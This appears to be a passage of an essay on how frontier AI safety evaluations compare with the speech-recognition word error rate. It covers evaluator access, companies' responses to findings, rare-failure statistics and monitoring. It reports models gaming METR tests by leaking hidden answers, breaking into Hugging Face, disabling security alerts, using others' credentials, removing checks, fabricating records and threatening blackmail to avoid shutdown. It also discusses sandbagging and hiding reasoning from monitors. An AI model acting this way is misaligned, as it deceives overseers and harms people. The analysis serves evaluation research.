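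The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions, published two months earlier, help show where the agreements fall short. OpenAI clearly met the request for several evaluators with different expertise. Transluce refused payment and controlled its own report, which is what the forum asked for on independence. Goodfire's independence is less clear. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes testing by a company's own staff, by contractors and by independent outsiders, and Goodfire's work, done mainly for OpenAI's researchers, looks closest to a contractor's. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

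The agreements do worse on openness. The forum would allow redactions only for a limited time and to protect critical interests, such as security or customers' privacy. Transluce can at least take its concerns directly to the oversight committee, as the forum wanted. Its published terms offer no specific protection against retaliation, and OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees who had worked closely with outside investigators. OpenAI says they shared information improperly, but evaluators could easily read the dismissals as a warning. The agreements plainly don't meet the condition that evaluators should have the same access as senior employees doing similar work.

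Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued on 29 September that outsiders needed access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later Apollo accepted much less. It probably thought a limited inspection was more useful than none, and it may be right. The episode also shows how little an evaluator has to bargain with. It can withhold its name and its work, but OpenAI can then use another evaluator or do without one. NIST never had to negotiate for access to a speech recogniser's output, because laboratories had to submit it to get a score.

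Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the terms may improve. However, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot. It also cites researchers at Nightingale, who had already criticized the agreements, as saying the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. This is one early report from a small outlet, and Apollo's own findings will be better evidence.

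### What companies do with the findings

An evaluator can get full access and find something dangerous, yet the finding may change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, published on 18 November 2026, examines how often this happens. It draws on 1,120 separate findings from 449 reports on frontier models, which government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

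Most of these findings did not call for a company to act. The researchers picked out 211 that were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met further criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific, proportionate public response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to say that it was responding to the finding.

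They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved a binding action.

Companies may have ignored fewer warnings than the 86% suggests. A developer might fix a problem quietly to avoid telling criminals where the weakness had been, or announce the fix without crediting the outsiders who found the fault. The researchers also had to judge which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate, and others might judge differently. Casper had signed the forum's letter and helped write *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, so he already favoured stronger outside evaluation. However, even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 significant ones would still have gone without a proportionate response. Outsiders also can't hold a company to account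 if they can't tell whether it has fixed a problem.

In the speech tests, a laboratory didn't need to respond to a bad score in public, because DARPA could act on it. An evaluator of frontier models usually depends on the developer, an official or a journalist to act on its report. The Belfer Center's researchers want formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those for food, drugs, transport and finance. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest a first step that needs no new law. After each assessment, a developer would publish which recommendations it accepts and how it will carry them out, then report on its progress. Serious problems would go to its board and, if the board failed to act, eventually to the government.

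### Conditions that companies set for themselves

A developer that nobody else can stop can still promise to pause its own work. Anthropic had pledged to pause development of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it rewrote the policy containing that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

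The change is understandable, because if Anthropic stopped and a less careful rival carried on, the world might be no safer and Anthropic would have lost its customers. But the original pledge was valuable because it applied when stopping was expensive, and the new version allows Anthropic to continue when competition is closest. Anthropic also needed no outsider's permission to make the change. A laboratory in DARPA's programme could help write the evaluation plan, but it could not drop the test because a rival was catching up.

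Companies sometimes withhold their own models. ITPro reported that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. This is a rare case of a failed test keeping a model off the market, and OpenAI both ran the test and made the decision.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's full findings, has also used its power to delay models. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that is often critical of OpenAI, quotes trial testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had delayed others by asking for more information. The group says that, according to Kolter, nobody pushed back, but that little is known about when or why the committee acted. The committee can therefore withhold a release from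 OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell which test result would make it do so.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on an online forum, argues that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build it, whereas evaluation regimes let them continue until someone shows that it is dangerous. In DARPA's programme, by contrast, the money stopped unless the agency renewed it. The essay quotes Britain's AI Security Institute, which says that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". That limitation also makes the essay's proposal harder to carry out, because developers would need a test that can establish safety.

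## Can a safety test settle doubts as word error rate did?

If developers had to show that a model was safe before releasing it, they would need a test whose result other people accepted. Speech researchers had such a test in word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the speaker said. Anyone who ran NIST's software on the same output and transcript would get the same figure, though a sceptic could still call the measure crude. A safety test often has no equivalent of the transcript, and a fairly safe model may make no mistakes to count.

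### What counts as a mistake

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation tests whether a model did the right thing with a particular input. A speech recogniser does the right thing when it writes down what the speaker said. When somebody asks a chatbot about the dose of a drug, the right response may depend on why the person wants to know, which the chatbot usually can't tell.

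Safety tests often count refusals because they are easy to count, according to Business Standard's account of the paper. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on such a test and leave people in danger without help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's view that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". A speech recogniser can't get a good word error rate by writing nothing, because every missing word counts as an error.

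Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced something closer to a word error rate for safety. Its index, released on 1 December, measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks. It gives customers a single number that doesn't come from the model's developer.

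But the index only measures how models respond to requests. During a hacking test, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. A model could lead the index and still launch an attack like that. Artificial Analysis calls the index a first step.

In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues describe their review of more than 400 benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the papers didn't clearly define what their benchmark was meant to measure. A test of "harmlessness" needs such a definition, unlike a test of reading handwritten digits.

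### Failures that hardly ever happen

Some safety failures are easy to recognise. Whether an agent broke into somebody else's server is about as clear as whether a speech recogniser wrote the wrong word. But such break-ins may be so rare that none happens during a test.

Speech tests produced plenty of errors to count. At the 13.5% error rate that NIST reported for the best broadcast news system in 1998, a test of 10,000 words would contain about 1,350 errors. If errors were independent of one another, that would be enough to estimate the true rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. One noisy recording can spoil many words, so errors aren't fully independent and the estimate would be rougher, but it would still be useful.

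Now suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and a tester runs it *n* times without seeing a failure. If the runs are independent, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can ask how high *p* could be before such a clean record became implausible. By the usual 95% standard, the limit is the value of *p* at which the chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

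Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
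| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. A model with 300 clean runs may never fail, but a model that fails once in 200 attempts would also have 300 clean runs more than a fifth of the time, so the test can't distinguish between them.

A developer can run a short question thousands of times, but long tasks are expensive to write and run. In January METR (2026) expanded the set of software tasks it uses to measure models' abilities to 228, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. If a safety test had 31 tasks of that length and a model completed each once without misbehaving, its failure rate could still be about 9%. Repeating each task ten times would give 310 runs, but they would still cover only 31 situations.

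That is one way the assumption of independence can fail. A tester may learn little more from 300 rewordings of the same request than from one. Anthropic's own records include failures that shared a cause. The company found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, so a tester who picked 300 of those runs at random would have had almost a 99% chance of finding none. However, the break-ins depended on internet access that the models were not supposed to have. The average rate is therefore too high for runs without access, where the models couldn't break into a real company, and too low for runs with it.

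The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Speech researchers had this problem in Godfrey's gap, but some users of frontier models also try to make the model fail, which users of speech recognisers did not. If a trick works 1% of the time, someone who tries it 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Safeguards also change the odds, which is why the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing the complete system as well as the model itself.

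A run counts as clean if the scorer detected nothing wrong. AI models now do much of the scoring, and Anthropic has cautioned, according to Business Standard, that they may overlook harmful information or favour longer answers. A scorer might pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. If scorers miss half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to about 6/*n*, so 300 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2%.

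Even an accurate count of failures does not measure how much harm each one would do. Word error rate also weights every mistake equally, but in the speech tests nobody had to worry that a single wrong word might be catastrophic.

Tests of dangerous abilities have a related weakness. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. A model that breaks into a computer has shown that it can, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. Barnett and Thiergart do think evaluators who make enough effort can assess some kinds of misuse. DARPA never needed an upper bound, because nobody was afraid that a speech recogniser might be better than its score.

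### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even measuring what a model can do may require a decision that changes the answer. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to use its software tasks to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it does not measure how long the model can keep running.

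Sol kept cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

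| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each scoring rule has some merit. Counting cheating as failure shows how well Sol did when it had to follow the rules, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with getting the answer, but not with the skill the task was meant to test. Leaving those attempts out seems neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

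METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other scores from OpenAI suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That may well be right, but the conclusion rests mainly on evidence from outside METR's own test, some of it supplied by the developer. DARPA's speech scorers also had to decide such things as whether to accept a corrected entry, but none of these decisions could have raised a score more than twentyfold.

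For a safety evaluation, the cheating was itself a finding. But METR thinks the detected rate of cheating can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks as well as on Sol.

### When a model recognises the test

A speech recogniser processes a recording the same way whether it comes from NIST or a customer. A frontier model may be able to tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and may then behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* adds that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

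If so, a test with no failures could mislead however many runs it included. The 3/*n* limit would still hold for the model's behavior in tests, but not elsewhere.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising because the obvious fear is that models behave better when they recognise a test. One possible reason for the result is that the models' behaviour in a test depends on what they think it is testing. Testers may not know whether a score overstates or understates how well a model behaves in real use, so they can't simply assume that real behaviour will be somewhat worse than the score.

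OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. A safety score may therefore still be useful for comparing models, which is mainly what DARPA wanted from word error rate. A falling error rate could help a manager defend a budget even if every figure was somewhat too low. But someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it will do serious harm, which a ranking doesn't show.

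Progress is also harder to judge in safety tests than in the speech tests, where fewer errors on new recordings were always a good sign. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that an ordinary test before release can't rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. A sceptic could fairly ask what result would reassure METR if a model with few faults may be more worrying than one with many. Any reassurance would have to come from evidence about why the faults disappeared.

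### Secrecy and the trouble with practice

The speech tests worked partly because laboratories shared their data and methods. But someone who finds a reliable way to make a model reveal dangerous instructions can't safely publish it, and an answer key to a test on biological weapons would itself be dangerous. Details of training and computing power are also commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out. DARPA was paying its entrants, so it could overcome the same reluctance to share by making them disclose their methods.

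Secrecy also makes results harder to trust. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from a network of government testing bodies, asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust their results. Reporting that much will sometimes conflict with safety. Letting a few outsiders see everything solves part of the problem, but everyone else then has to trust those outsiders, whereas any laboratory could run NIST's scorer itself.

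OpenAI has recently proposed a shared measure of model ability that includes perplexity, which IBM's speech group used in the 1970s to work out how hard its tasks were. Applied to a model, perplexity measures how well it predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on a TechCrunch report, says that the company wants developers to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of ability. It suggests defining these levels by combining perplexity with other evaluations.

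The perplexity figure would only determine when a developer has to produce evidence of safety, and doesn't measure safety itself. It isn't yet much of a common measure either, because it depends on the text the tester chooses and on how each model divides that text up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' values, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code.

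Speech researchers also improved their systems by testing them constantly and keeping whatever lowered the error rate. A system had only a limited number of ways to get fewer words wrong on recordings it hadn't been trained on, and most of them made it a better recogniser. A safety score usually counts detected misbehaviour, so a model can improve its score by behaving better or by hiding its misbehaviour more successfully. Training that rewards a better score may encourage either. Church and Hestness had a similar worry about the translation score BLEU that turned out to be unfounded, but the translation systems weren't hiding their errors.

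Developers therefore avoid some of the practice that helped speech researchers. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check it for signs of bad intentions. If training punished suspicious reasoning, a model might learn to stop writing it down. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI wants to hide the reasoning from the automated graders that score models during training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, when the company added a new monitor to its riskier training tasks, it changed the design so that models would have no incentive to evade the monitor.

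These precautions may not be enough. A company that keeps adjusting its training until a model passes is still selecting for models that pass, even if no grader sees the reasoning. A public index also gives developers that want to lead it a reason to practise on the public tests it includes.

### Saying what the score is supposed to show

Psychologists have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test provides evidence about such a thing. Bean and colleagues want AI researchers to adopt the idea. They also recommend checking whether a test reflects real-world conditions and agrees with other tests of the same thing.

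In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) reduces this to two questions she learned to ask about biology papers: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Suppose a model refuses 490 of 500 harmful requests and its developer says it is safe to release. The developer is assuming that the 500 requests resemble what people will ask, that the ten failures were minor, that the model would still refuse on a second attempt, and that it behaves the same way outside tests. Once the developer writes these assumptions down, other people can challenge them.

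Companies often leave this step out. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on an online forum, complains that developers publish strong results on dangerous abilities but seldom explain why those results show that a model is safe. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had expert teams work on biology problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that matching the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's next biological threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but asked what number would have crossed it. ARPA's study group had set such a number for speech in 1971, a limit of 10% semantic error, before anyone built a system.

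Alarming results need the same scrutiny. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report in which Britain's AI Security Institute found that many tests for scheming (secretly working against the people in charge) relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. In one well-known Anthropic experiment, models threatened to blackmail a man who planned to switch them off. The researchers set out to get this result and kept closing off the models' other options until they got it. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, defended this as a way of showing people what the risks look like. That is reasonable if readers understand that the experiment shows what a model can do and doesn't measure how often it will do it.

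Asking what a score means can stop people from overstating it in either direction, but it can't supply the missing evidence. A company that admits it doesn't know whether its test resembles real use may still have no better test.

### What better tests would fix

Anthropic published its own advice on 13 November 2026, and admitted that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". According to Business Standard, the company recommends that testers decide what they want to measure before they start, and ask psychologists, biologists or other specialists what a good response would look like. They should measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers. Ryan adds that they should check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and describe their set-up so that others can repeat the test.

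The tests themselves should follow whole conversations, which is the main change to them. People often get harmful information out of a model gradually, so one AI plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model says. In an example Business Standard describes, the user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a partner. Each question may look harmless by itself. The model fails if it gives a bad response at any point.

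This rule can greatly change a score. A model with a 1% chance of giving a bad response each time, independently, would fail about 18% of conversations with 20 responses. In practice the chance would probably rise as the user kept pushing, so single-question tests could be even more misleading.

Much of this would have been familiar to Wayne and NIST. These measures would reduce the vagueness and make real improvements easier to tell from noise. But reporting uncertainty honestly doesn't make 300 runs any more informative about failures that happen once in a million uses. A more realistic simulated user may make the test harder for the model to recognise, but testers would still struggle to prove that it hadn't. New questions help only until developers train their models on them.

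### Watching models in training and at work

Developers can also look for misbehaviour outside tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and while its employees use them. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off. Developers would probably not have thought to test for that misunderstanding in advance. Real work also avoids the problem that models can recognise tests, and it provides more runs than any set of long tests could.

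That only helps if the monitors work. OpenAI acknowledges that they may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that its researchers don't use models as its customers do. When a safeguard blocks a harmful action, researchers also can't see what the model would have done next. And because users and tasks keep changing, a rise in misbehaviour may be due to harder tasks rather than a worse model.

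To make comparisons fairer, OpenAI has different models continue the same real conversations, with names and other identifying details removed. This comes close to giving every laboratory the same recordings. But when the task involves tools, another model has to invent the tools' responses, and inconsistencies can reveal to the model being tested that the situation isn't real.

OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors. They change a task repeatedly to see what will make a model misbehave, and have found models using other people's passwords and credentials, removing checks that got in their way, and making up replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search can find failures that ordinary use would take years to reveal. It can't show how common those failures are, because the auditors look where they expect trouble. If they find nothing, they may not have looked hard enough.

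### Arguments that combine the evidence

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, some developers now try to combine several kinds in a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a safety case as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can easily make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Even so, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said in November that the company had started using them and that models must pass a safety review before each new stage of training or release.

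The *Risk Report* that Anthropic published for August 2026 shows what such an argument looks like. One section asks whether a model might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that the company didn't intend. It says that severe hidden problems of this kind throughout a model's behaviour are very unlikely, and gives four reasons:

- earlier Anthropic models did not turn out this way;
- Anthropic has learned something from deliberately training models to misbehave;
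- the particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it;
- its assessment of the models' behaviour makes it unlikely.

Other claims are that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misbehaviour.

A structure like this helps when one piece of evidence is weak. If models recognise more tests than Anthropic thinks, the fourth reason becomes weaker, but the first three may survive. However, several parts of the argument could share the same flaw. Suppose a test and a monitor each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one in 100 will get past both. If every model that fools the test also fools the monitor, one in ten will. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should have to state and defend such assumptions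 when they rely on evaluations.

People can disagree about how much today's methods support the argument. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, doubts that current assessments are critical yet, because models like Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. The writer is unsure whether the same methods would reliably catch a dangerous model a year later, when more may depend on them.

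Someone also has to check the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether its conclusion follows from the evidence, but they can't tell whether the evidence is accurate or whether Anthropic left something out, which is why wider access matters.

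Better access still won't make everyone agree. Shortly before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. The estimate concerned a different internal model of similar ability. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating research. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that the company could not say this with confidence after METR's report. Neither side could settle the disagreement by rerunning a scorer.
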